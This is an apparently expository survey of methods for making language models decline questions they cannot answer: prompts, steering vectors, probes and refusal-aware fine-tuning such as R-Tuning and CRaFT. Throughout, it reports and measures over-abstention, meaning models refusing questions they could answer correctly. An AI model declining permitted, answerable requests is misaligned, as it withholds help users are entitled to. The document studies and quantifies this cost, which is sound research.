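# Steering and training language models to decline questions they cannot answer

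## What it means to decline well, and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It can always predict a next word, so it will usually give a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not it learned the fact in training. Researchers call the resulting confident false answers hallucinations. Abstention is when the model instead declines to answer, with "I don't know" or similar words, because it lacks the necessary knowledge or information.

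Developers try to make models abstain more often in a few ways. They can add a prompt instruction telling the model to answer only when certain. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, with "I don't know" as the target wherever the model would have been wrong. They can change the scores and rewards so that a wrong guess is penalized more than an admission of ignorance. Or they can steer the model by changing the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without changing its weights.

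Any of these methods could in principle eliminate hallucinations, since a model that declines every question never gives a false answer. What matters is how many correct answers the model withholds. To measure this, researchers must first decide which questions a model should decline, and their papers differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Three reasons to decline

A question is *unknown* to a model when it has an answer that the model does not reliably produce. The birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist may be unknown to a small model and known to a large one. A question is *unanswerable* when no model could answer it from what it is given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025), a collection of test sets for abstention, distinguishes six kinds of unanswerable question: the question omits a premise it depends on, nobody knows the answer yet, the question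 contains a false assumption, it asks for an opinion, it has several readings, or its answer has changed since the model's training. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has several readings because more than one film has that title.

A model may also have all the information needed to answer a harmful request, such as how to pick the lock on someone's front door, and still decline because its developers trained it to. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) groups all three cases under "abstention" and sorts them by whether the reason lies in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Keeping "refusal" for harmful requests avoids some confusion, though many papers use it interchangeably with "abstention".

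These categories are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. A question whose answer has changed since training does have an answer, so it behaves much like an unknown one. Researchers who want questions that a model certainly cannot answer often ask about an invented subject, such as who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. No such novel exists, so the question is strictly unanswerable, but such questions are commonly used to represent missing knowledge. This is convenient but a little risky, because the model only has to detect an unfamiliar name. A real but obscure novel is a harder case, since its name may be familiar and the model may partly recall its author.

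Anyone can read a question with a missing premise and label it unanswerable for good, but whether a question is unknown depends on the model, so that label can change when the model does. The right next step is to ask a clarifying question if a premise is missing and to search if a fact is missing. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction with a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions. Models had to answer, declare the question defective, or declare that it exceeded their abilities. Each type of declaration receives an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines the share of relevant cases the model caught with the share of its declarations that were right.

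On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 for spotting defective questions and 4.0 for recognising its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. GPT-4o had a much smaller gap, with 78.2 and 66.6. A model also loses points if it declines but gives the wrong reason, so the 4.0 does not mean that Qwen3-8B guessed nearly every time. Still, a test made only of defective questions would have made Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o look fairly similar, even though their scores for recognising their own limits differ by more than 60 points. Questions that test those limits are the ones most people have in mind when they complain of hallucination.

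Even among unanswerable questions, success on one kind predicts little about success on another. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, a 2025 paper on a prompting method, reports abstention accuracy of 0.638 to 0.719 on questions whose answers nobody knows, but 0.173 to 0.423 on questions with missing context.

### Deciding what a model knows

To test whether a model knows the answer to a question, researchers compare its answer with a recorded true answer. One answer is weak evidence, because models normally choose each next word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and may answer differently the next time. The model may also guess correctly by luck or be marked wrong because of a formatting slip, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes mislabelled training data to both. More careful studies therefore ask each question many times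 and set cut-offs on the share of correct answers.

*When to Trust Context* (2025), for example, draws 32 answers per question at a fixed temperature. It calls a question "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers are correct, "maybe known" from 30% up to 85%, "weakly known" above zero but below 30%, and "unknown" at zero. The idea comes from a scheme that Gekhman and colleagues published in 2024, which other papers adapt differently. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) varies the example questions in the prompt and reserves "highly known" for facts the model gets right every time. A fact the model gets right on 31 of 32 attempts is therefore "highly known" under the first rule but only "maybe known" under the second.

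Many researchers drop questions that fall between the cut-offs for "known" and "unknown". One rule, used in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), is to ask each question ten times, label it known after seven or more correct answers and unknown after seven or more wrong ones, and drop the rest. A question that the model gets right exactly half the time would be dropped about 66% of the time and labeled known or unknown about 17% of the time each. Labels near the middle are therefore partly noise, so dropping these questions makes sense for anyone who wants clean training examples.

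Leaving out the questions that a model half-remembers makes much less sense for testing. Deciding whether to answer or decline is hardest on these questions, so a test without them makes every method look better than it would in daily use, where a chatbot gets them along with all the others. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) discarded in-between cases before splitting their data into training and test sets, so the test set had none either. They accept some labelling errors, since reasonably accurate labels were enough for their purpose of studying a mechanism.

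Repeating a question in the same words can also mislead, because the wording itself may cause the model's error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased each question 30 times without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and the randomness. Some wrong answers turned right under at least one variant, while others never did. Kim and colleagues treat a fact as accessible if any variant produced the right answer. Their labels settled at about ten paraphrases. Because more paraphrases can only move a question from "never right" to "sometimes right", any count of truly missing facts is an upper limit.

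"Accessible" is also a generous standard. Among the questions that the model got right at least once, the median share of correct answers over the 30 paraphrases was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A rule requiring seven correct answers out of ten would classify nearly all of these questions as unknown. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a definition that is further removed from what the model outputs. It counts a fact as known if the model scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. By this definition, a model can know a fact that it seldom produces. This ranking test is better for determining what the weights contain, but repeated asking is better for predicting whether the next answer will be right.

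Wrong answers also differ in how consistent they are. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) classes a question as "unconfident unknown" when the model's wrong answers agree no more than chance would predict, as when five attempts yield Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune. If all five attempts gave the same wrong planet, the question would be "confident unknown". A method that looks for disagreement between attempts can catch the first case but not the second.

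### Counting what a method costs

Once the questions are labelled, four quantities describe how a model declines. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model attempts. The *hallucination rate* is the share of unknown or unanswerable questions that it attempts. *Over-abstention* is declining questions that the model could have answered correctly, usually reported as a share of the known questions. Papers also call it over-refusal or false abstention. *Separation* is how well a method distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, regardless of where the cut-off is set.

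An example shows why any one of these numbers is not very informative on its own. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions by default, getting 600 right and 400 wrong. Method A makes it decline 240 of the questions it got wrong and 180 of those it got right. Method B makes it decline the same 240, but only 60 of those it got right. For comparison, the table includes a method that declines 60% of all questions at random.

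| | No method | Random | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given | 600 | 240 | 420 | 540 |
| Wrong answers given | 400 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 58% | 70% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 40% | 40% | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| Correct answers lost per hallucination avoided | n/a | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

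If a paper reported only the hallucination rate, the three methods would look equally good, even though one of them declines at random. The last row is the most useful for choosing a method, although it depends on the mix of questions. If the model had known 900 of the 1,000 answers and method A had still declined the same shares of known and unknown questions, it would have lost 270 correct answers to avoid 60 hallucinations, or 4.5 for each. An indiscriminate method loses more correct answers per hallucination avoided as the model's knowledge improves.

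Most methods score how doubtful each question is, and the model declines those past a cut-off. The score may be an explicit estimate of confidence or a tendency implicit in the model's weights. A *threshold shift* moves the cut-off, so that the model declines more (or less) often on known and unknown questions alike. Better separation means that the score ranks unknown questions as more doubtful than known ones more reliably. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unknown question ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen known one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

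Methods A and B differ in how well they separate known from unknown questions. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, method A's results imply an AUROC of about 0.71 and method B's about 0.86. With a looser cut-off, so that A declines only 60 known questions, as B does, A declines about 123 unknown questions instead of 240, and wrong answers make up 34% of those it gives. With a cut-off tight enough to lower A's hallucination rate from 40% to 20%, over-abstention rises from 30% to about 53%. A paper could report this second change as halving hallucinations, even though A's ranking of the questions would not have improved.

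Papers that report both a ranking score and results at a fixed cut-off let readers distinguish how well a model separates the questions and where it sets the cut-off. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten models leaned towards answering just before the first word of the reply. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but at the models' own cut-off, 27% of the unanswerable questions still fell on the side of answering. A fine-tuned model that only answers or declines gives one point on the curve, so comparing such models reveals little about separation unless their coverage or over-abstention is equal.

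Tests such as AbstentionBench mix in answerable questions to guard against models that decline everything. In the version of AbstentionBench that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used, 3,678 of 8,220 prompts (44.7%) were unanswerable, so a model that declined every prompt would have been wrong on more than half.

Papers use different names for these measures, and sometimes define the same name differently. Wen and colleagues define "abstention recall" so that a wrong answer to an answerable question counts as a missed chance to decline. An and colleagues exclude such answers from theirs and use only the questions that the original model got wrong. *FAITH* (2026) sorts replies into six groups, by whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. One group is for questions that the model happens to get right without knowing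 the answer, a case that has no cell in the tables of Wen and colleagues or An and colleagues.

Researchers also use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, drawn from five leading conferences, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

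Measuring how well a model declines also requires deciding which replies count as declining. The simplest method searches for the phrase "I don't know". AbstentionBench instead has a second language model judge replies by written criteria. Under these criteria, a reply that points out a flaw in the question counts as abstention, but a direct answer without sufficient caveats does not. A reply such as "I can't be sure, but I suppose it was 1912", which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention, is hard to classify with either method.

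### Reading and editing a model from the inside

Understanding steering requires some knowledge of how a model works inside. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model often used in this research, the vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers. After the last layer, a model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Because each layer only adds to the vector, an experimenter can also add something between layers, and the later layers will compute with the altered total.

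A *steering vector* is the thing that the experimenter adds. The commonest recipe takes a difference of averages. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that share a template, such as "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" and "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?". They ran 64 such pairs through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question. If the average over the questions that call for a decline is $\bar{x}^{+}$ and the average over the others is $\bar{x}^{-}$, the direction and the edit are

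$$r = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}, \qquad x' = x + m\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, ideally leaving only the part of the activations that goes with declining. The number $m$ sets how strongly steering pushes the model towards declining, or towards answering if $m$ is negative.

Itai and colleagues found that the edit worked best in the middle layers. Editing the early layers often reduced the output to broken or repetitive text, as did too large an $m$. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect, which is good evidence that the particular direction matters. The templates mattered as well, since directions from questions of unrelated origin had weaker effects. But adding the vector also made the model decline questions it should have answered, so at least part of the vector's effect is to shift the threshold for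 declining.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. It is often a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream plus a constant, and researchers train it on questions already labeled as known or unknown to the model. Such a probe defines a flat boundary in the space of activations, with known questions on one side and unknown ones on the other, and distance from the boundary serves as a measure of confidence. An and colleagues found that the two groups separated cleanly far from the boundary but overlapped heavily near it, in the "gray zone" of their title. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it when composing a reply requires intervening on the activations.

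A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels at first. It is a small extra network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of many possible ingredients, called latents, of which only a few are active at any moment:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j + b.$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is how active latent $j$ is on this input, $d_j$ is that latent's fixed direction and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active latents, in the hope that each latent will represent something a person can recognise. Searching among these latents, Ferrando and colleagues found some that respond almost only to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond almost only to names it cannot. Adding $d_j$ to the residual stream is another way to steer the model.

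These tools can also test more directly whether the three reasons for declining have a common basis inside a model. Researchers compute a direction for each reason and compare the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for unknown matters and harmful requests across six models. Itai and colleagues got 0.19 for the corresponding pair in Qwen3-4B, 0.16 between ambiguous and unknown questions, and 0.09 between ambiguous and harmful ones. All three are small, but larger than the roughly 0.02 or less that random directions in a space of that size would give.

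Much of the gap between 0.7 and 0.19 probably comes from differences in study design. Son and colleagues kept only the prompts that all six models correctly declined or correctly answered, so both of their directions contrast actual declines with actual answers. They also report the figure from the layer where the two directions agree best. Itai and colleagues did not choose prompts by how the model behaved, and they compared directions from different layers, taking each from the layer where it had the most effect.

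In both papers, the overlap is lopsided. A probe that Son and colleagues trained to recognise harmful requests also picked out unknown ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on unknown requests managed only 58% to 63% on harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B about an invented character, Susie Trenton, in the film *When We First Met*. The model at first showed that it did not recognise the name, but after they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it answered that Emily Lacey, an actress who does not exist, had played the part. Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions also made the model decline fewer questions about invented subjects, but it barely changed how often the model refused harmful requests.

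## Instructions to answer only when certain

The easiest way to make a model decline more often is to tell it to. An instruction needs no training examples or access to the model's activations, and it adds only a few words to each question. A method that takes more work is worth using only if it does better.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) compared two prompts for questions about a passage of text. The standard prompt supplies the passage and the question and asks for an answer. The "abstain-aware" prompt also tells the model to check first whether the question can be answered from the passage, and adds: "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'."

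The added instructions don't change the model's weights, so they add no knowledge, but they make the model more likely to begin its reply with "unanswerable". Ideally, this likelihood rises a lot when the passage lacks the answer and very little when the passage contains it. Whether that happens depends on how well the model could already tell the two cases apart.

The instruction also clarifies the task. One unanswerable test item asks when the NBA added the three-point line but provides a passage about a soccer league. A model that answers "1979" from memory is correct, but the test counts the answer as a failure to abstain. The standard prompt does not rule out answering from memory, so some of the improvement from the abstain-aware prompt probably comes from clearer rules.

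### What the instruction gains and costs

Lavi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, two fairly small open models, on four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about Wikipedia passages, including unanswerable ones that look plausible. RepLiQA uses documents that people wrote for the dataset and that are not on the web, so a model cannot answer from memory. Natural Questions contains questions from real users, and MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several paragraphs. For these last two, the dataset's curators made questions unanswerable by replacing a paragraph containing needed information with a similar one without it. Each test set had 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

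The paper gives the share of unanswerable questions each model declined. Because the test sets are evenly split, the share of answerable questions declined can be calculated from its macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for the two kinds of question. The last column below divides the rise in answerable questions declined by the rise in unanswerable questions declined.

| Dataset | Model | Unanswerable declined, standard → abstain-aware | Answerable declined (derived) | Answerable lost per unanswerable caught |
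|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama | 30.1% → 57.3% | 1% → 4% | 0.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Gemma | 24.4% → 64.9% | <1% → 3% | 0.1 |
| RepLiQA | Llama | 15.4% → 41.9% | <1% → <1% | 0.0 |
| RepLiQA | Gemma | 8.4% → 33.1% | <1% → <1% | 0.0 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 47.9% → 63.7% | 7% → 13% | 0.4 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma | 57.1% → 79.0% | 5% → 17% | 0.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama | 69.1% → 89.1% | 17% → 48% | 1.6 |
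| MuSiQue | Gemma | 48.8% → 82.3% | 6% → 24% | 0.5 |

The instruction raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 16 to 41 percentage points in all eight cases. On SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA it had almost no downside, but it was also far from sufficient. Even with the instruction, Gemma attempted two thirds of the unanswerable RepLiQA questions, which it could answer only by misreading the passage or inventing something.

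On MuSiQue, the share of answerable questions that Llama declined rose from a sixth to nearly half. It declined about three more answerable questions for every two more unanswerable ones, and its macro-F1 fell from 76.1 to 69.6, the only fall among the eight cases. The drop in correct answers is somewhat smaller than the increase in declined answerable questions shown in the table, since Llama would have answered some of those questions wrong.

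These rates also indicate whether the instruction improved separation or only shifted the threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, each pair of rates implies an AUROC. For Llama, switching from the standard prompt to the abstain-aware one raises the implied AUROC from 0.84 to 0.85 on Natural Questions and lowers it from 0.85 to 0.82 on MuSiQue. Excluding RepLiQA, where the rates on answerable questions are too close to zero for the calculation, the AUROC never changes by more than about 0.03.

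So the instruction almost entirely shifted the models' threshold for answering. This was still very useful on SQuAD 2.0, where the default threshold was so lax that a stricter one made the models decline many more unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. On MuSiQue, Llama already declined most unanswerable questions by default, and the additional questions it declined under a stricter threshold were mostly answerable. The models' activations separated the two kinds of question better. On average, a direction that Lavi and colleagues read from them detected more of the unanswerable questions than either prompt did.

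### Why larger models and longer reasoning did not help

Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than a passage that lacks the answer. *AbstentionBench* contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, drawn from 20 datasets. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in existing test problems.

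They ran 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. Recall was close to perfect on a set of questions with unknowable answers but close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset from which they had removed all information about the patient. Averaged over the datasets, model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

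Larger models have usually learned more facts, which should reduce the number of questions they cannot answer. The extra facts help little with the dog owner's question, because the model has to detect that the weight is missing. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that answered more accurately were less likely to abstain.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, did worse than the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 43%, against 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions, so their training had not simply failed. OpenAI's o1 is an exception, with a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of the non-reasoning GPT-4o.

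Longer reasoning did not increase abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with length, but abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and fell on another. The models often invented the missing information and continued. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain explicitly.

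Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training discourage abstention. A model rewarded only for verifiably correct answers gets no reward for responding "the question does not say". They found some support in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiable answers, although at the 8-billion size the average fell only from 53% to 51%.

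Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that described when a model should not answer. It raised recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, for both ordinary and reasoning models. Precision, the share of declined questions that were unanswerable, did not fall significantly. The researchers doubt that the prompt addresses the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

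Stable precision does not rule out a rise in over-abstention. Suppose a model declines 600 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 60 of 1,000 answerable ones. If a prompt raises these numbers to 800 and 80, precision stays at 91% while over-abstention rises by a third. The absolute recall figures are also uncertain, because the language model that judged the replies missed about one in six of the abstentions that human annotators identified.

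### Newer models

These results come mostly from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Two tests from 2026 suggest that later models still rarely decline on their own. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical questions with information missing or the correct option removed. GPT-4o abstained most often (38%), and the newer GPT-5 hallucinated most often (81%).

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, on short factual questions. All five answered every question, whether asked directly or told to reason step by step. They were wrong 39% to 41% of the time when asked directly and 40% to 42% when reasoning step by step. GPT-5.5 was no more accurate than Llama 3 8B, which is odd given how much they differ in size. The reference answers may be noisy, so comparisons between prompts for the same model are more trustworthy than the absolute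 error rates.

The same paper then had each model question itself before answering, with a check that returned "I don't know" when the model's confidence was too low. In the version that abstained most, the share of questions answered fell to between 81% and 85%, and wrong answers fell to between 26% and 30% of all questions. GPT-5.5 lost about one correct answer for every three wrong ones it avoided, whereas declining questions at random would have lost more than four. A prompting procedure can therefore draw out some of a model's knowledge of its own limits, though GPT-5.5 still answered 30% of the questions wrongly.

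### Whether models obey the instruction

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports some of the most favourable results for a plain instruction, but on a very small test. The test had 50 hand-built items, ten each of five types: answerable questions, questions whose context lacked the answer, questions with two contradictory sources, questions with related but insufficient context, and unanswerable questions paired with a demand for a confident answer. A system prompt told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

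Without the instruction, GPT-4o answered 15 of the 50 items when it should have abstained, GPT-4o-mini 19 and GPT-3.5-turbo 25. With it, these counts fell to zero, zero and three. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions. In this sample, GPT-4o avoided 15 hallucinations and lost one answer. Zero errors on 40 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and one wrong refusal in ten is compatible with almost any rate below 45%. Hintsanen ran no significance tests and presents the work as a proof of concept.

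Hintsanen also built an external check that blocks a reply if it changes when the model answers again or sees the question reworded, or if it shares few words with the supplied context. Combining this check with the instruction takes about 22 model calls per question. On the 50 items, the combination scored the same as the instruction alone for the two GPT-4o models and avoided one more hallucination for GPT-3.5-turbo.

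In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, with an empty context. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo on only 62. The check alone made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain on all 100. This test measures obedience more than knowledge, since even a correct answer counts as a hallucination. Only replies beginning with the word "abstain" count as abstentions, so a model that wrote "I don't know" would have failed.

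How often a model abstains also depends on how the prompt offers that option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) collects several findings on this from other researchers. An explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions, and adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false items inflated abstention. In another experiment, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even though its instructions set a confidence threshold of only 10% for answering. Stating a numerical penalty for wrong answers has little effect, according to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025).

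### How far to rely on a prompt

There is a good case for relying on an instruction alone, without further training. Lavi and colleagues' instruction more than doubled abstention on SQuAD 2.0 for Gemma and almost doubled it for Llama, while the models declined at most 4% of answerable questions. Hintsanen's instruction eliminated the measured hallucinations of two models with a single call per question. Developers should try such an instruction before paying for fine-tuning, and researchers who compare a new method only with a model that was not told to abstain when uncertain will overstate the gain.

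The argument against these instructions is that their effect varies widely. The same wording made Llama decline almost no answerable questions on RepLiQA but nearly a third of them on MuSiQue, and a developer cannot tell in advance which dataset new users' questions will resemble. Prompts also give developers little control over how often a model answers. With a separate confidence score, a developer can choose any coverage (the share of questions answered) by moving the cut-off, whereas each prompt wording gives only one result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, note that prompting is a poor way to change how often a model answers, even when the model has been trained to abstain.

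Both arguments are consistent with the instruction shifting the model's threshold for answering. The instruction is worth using only if the model can already tell which questions it can't answer but answers them anyway. Most of the evidence so far concerns unanswerable questions, which a model can often identify by reading the prompt carefully. Careful reading doesn't help it identify questions that have an answer it doesn't know. When Ren and colleagues explicitly let models say that a question exceeded their abilities, Qwen3-8B still scored close to zero for recognising its own limits.

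## Refusal-aware instruction tuning

An instruction to decline when uncertain is worded the same whatever the model knows. Fine-tuning can use examples chosen for one model, with the answers replaced or marked where that model was wrong. If this works, the model gets better at ranking questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly, and not only at setting the threshold for declining.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method that much of the later work builds on. It attributed part of the hallucination problem to ordinary instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a raw model to follow requests. Its examples always contain an answer, so the model learns to answer even questions about facts it doesn't know.

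### How R-Tuning works

The model first answers every question in a training set once. If its answer matches the recorded one, the question goes into the "certain" set. Otherwise, it goes into the "uncertain" set.

The main version of R-Tuning then rewrites the training targets. Every question keeps its correct answer, even if the model got it wrong. The answer is followed by a fixed check, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. For example, if the model does not know that Hippolyte Le Bas died in Paris, the target is "Paris", followed by the check and "I am unsure", so the model learns the correct answer while also learning to say it is unsure.

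A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answers to uncertain questions with expressions of ignorance, which is closer to how later papers use the term "refusal-aware tuning". Zhang and colleagues drew on 16 expressions from earlier work on unanswerable questions, including "There is no right answer" and "There is much debate". These are false when the question has a settled answer that the model doesn't know. One tuned model's response to the question about Le Bas was that it was impossible to know where he died.

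Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model in the standard way, computing the loss only on the answer and the tag. At test time, the main version answers every question. The researchers then append the check and the words "I am", and measure the probability the model assigns to "sure" as the next word.

Another variant splits the questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers, measured by entropy, becomes the uncertain set. This version scored higher than the single-attempt split in 8 of 12 comparisons.

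### What R-Tuning gained

Zhang and colleagues scored the main version by average precision (AP). They ranked a model's answers by a confidence value that combined the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure", and then computed

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of the top $k$ answers that are correct, and $R_k$ is the share of all the model's correct answers that fall in the top $k$. If a model gets two questions out of four right and ranks them first and third, its AP is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the model's accuracy.

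Zhang and colleagues used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They trained on half of the subject areas in each dataset and tested on new questions from those areas ("in-domain") and from the other half ("out-of-domain"). The models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, all small and now old.

R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The three largest gains were all for LLaMA-13B, from 51.9 to 68.9 on in-domain MMLU, from 67.4 to 77.4 on out-of-domain MMLU, and from 64.1 to 77.3 on out-of-domain ParaRel. The other nine differences were under 3.5 points in either direction. OpenLLaMA-3B scored about 25 on MMLU with either method, the score expected from guessing among four options, so there was little knowledge for the tag to rank.

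Because the main version withholds no answers, AP does not depend on how many answers a model withholds, but the results for R-Tuning-R do show this number. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from R-Tuning-R's accuracy and answer rate, with ordinary fine-tuning as the comparison.

| Test set | Model | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy, ordinary tuning | Correct answers lost per wrong one avoided | Same, declining at random |
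|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 7B | 44% | 86% | 64% | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| ParaRel, in-domain | 13B | 44% | 87% | 67% | 1.02 | 1.99 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 7B | 28% | 70% | 43% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 13B | 30% | 76% | 42% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 7B | 10% | 46% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 13B | 43% | 57% | 43% | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 7B | 13% | 56% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
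| MMLU, out-of-domain | 13B | 48% | 67% | 51% | 0.57 | 1.05 |

On ParaRel, the 13B model lost about half as many correct answers as it would have by declining at random, even in subject areas it had not trained on. It had become better at separating questions it could answer from those it could not. On MMLU, the 7B model declined about nine in ten questions and chose them only slightly better than chance.

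Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser training rule that accepted either the correct answer or "unknown", whichever the model found easier. On out-of-domain ParaRel questions, the 13B model then answered 56% of them instead of 30%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 76% to 60%. They concluded that no fine-tuning method can give both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because the model's knowledge is limited.

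### Why tuned models decline too often

A tuned model may decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, traced this to two conflicts in the training data.

They call the first one static conflict. A model may know where one minor tennis player was born but not another. Its internal representations of the two questions are nearly identical, but it is trained to answer one and to say "I don't know" to the other, so it can't easily learn a rule that satisfies both. To measure how common this is, Zhu and colleagues counted the refusal-labelled questions whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with that of at least one answer-labelled question. The share was substantial across the models and datasets they tried. Their training sets contained four refusals for every answer, which probably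 makes the model decline in many of these cases.

The second is dynamic conflict. The labels record what the model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues measured this change with a "rehearsal", in which they briefly trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well and then retested it on all the questions. Among the MMLU questions for which the model had given the right option a probability below one half, 69% improved. This counts even slight improvements, so fewer than 69% became known. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions, the figure was 12%.

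R-Tuning's results fit this explanation. On in-domain ParaRel, LLaMA-13B got 42% of the questions right before tuning and 67% after ordinary tuning. The refusal-tuned version attempted 44%, which is close to the share the original model got right and far below what the model could have learned to answer.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, removes the questions that cause the conflicts:

1. Score each training question for correctness and for certainty. For open-ended questions, correctness is the share of ten answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to each other.
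2. Run the rehearsal and score the questions again.
3. Keep a wrongly answered question as a refusal example only if its correctness fell during the rehearsal.
4. From what remains, use the correct questions with the highest certainty as answer examples and the incorrect ones with the lowest certainty as refusal examples.

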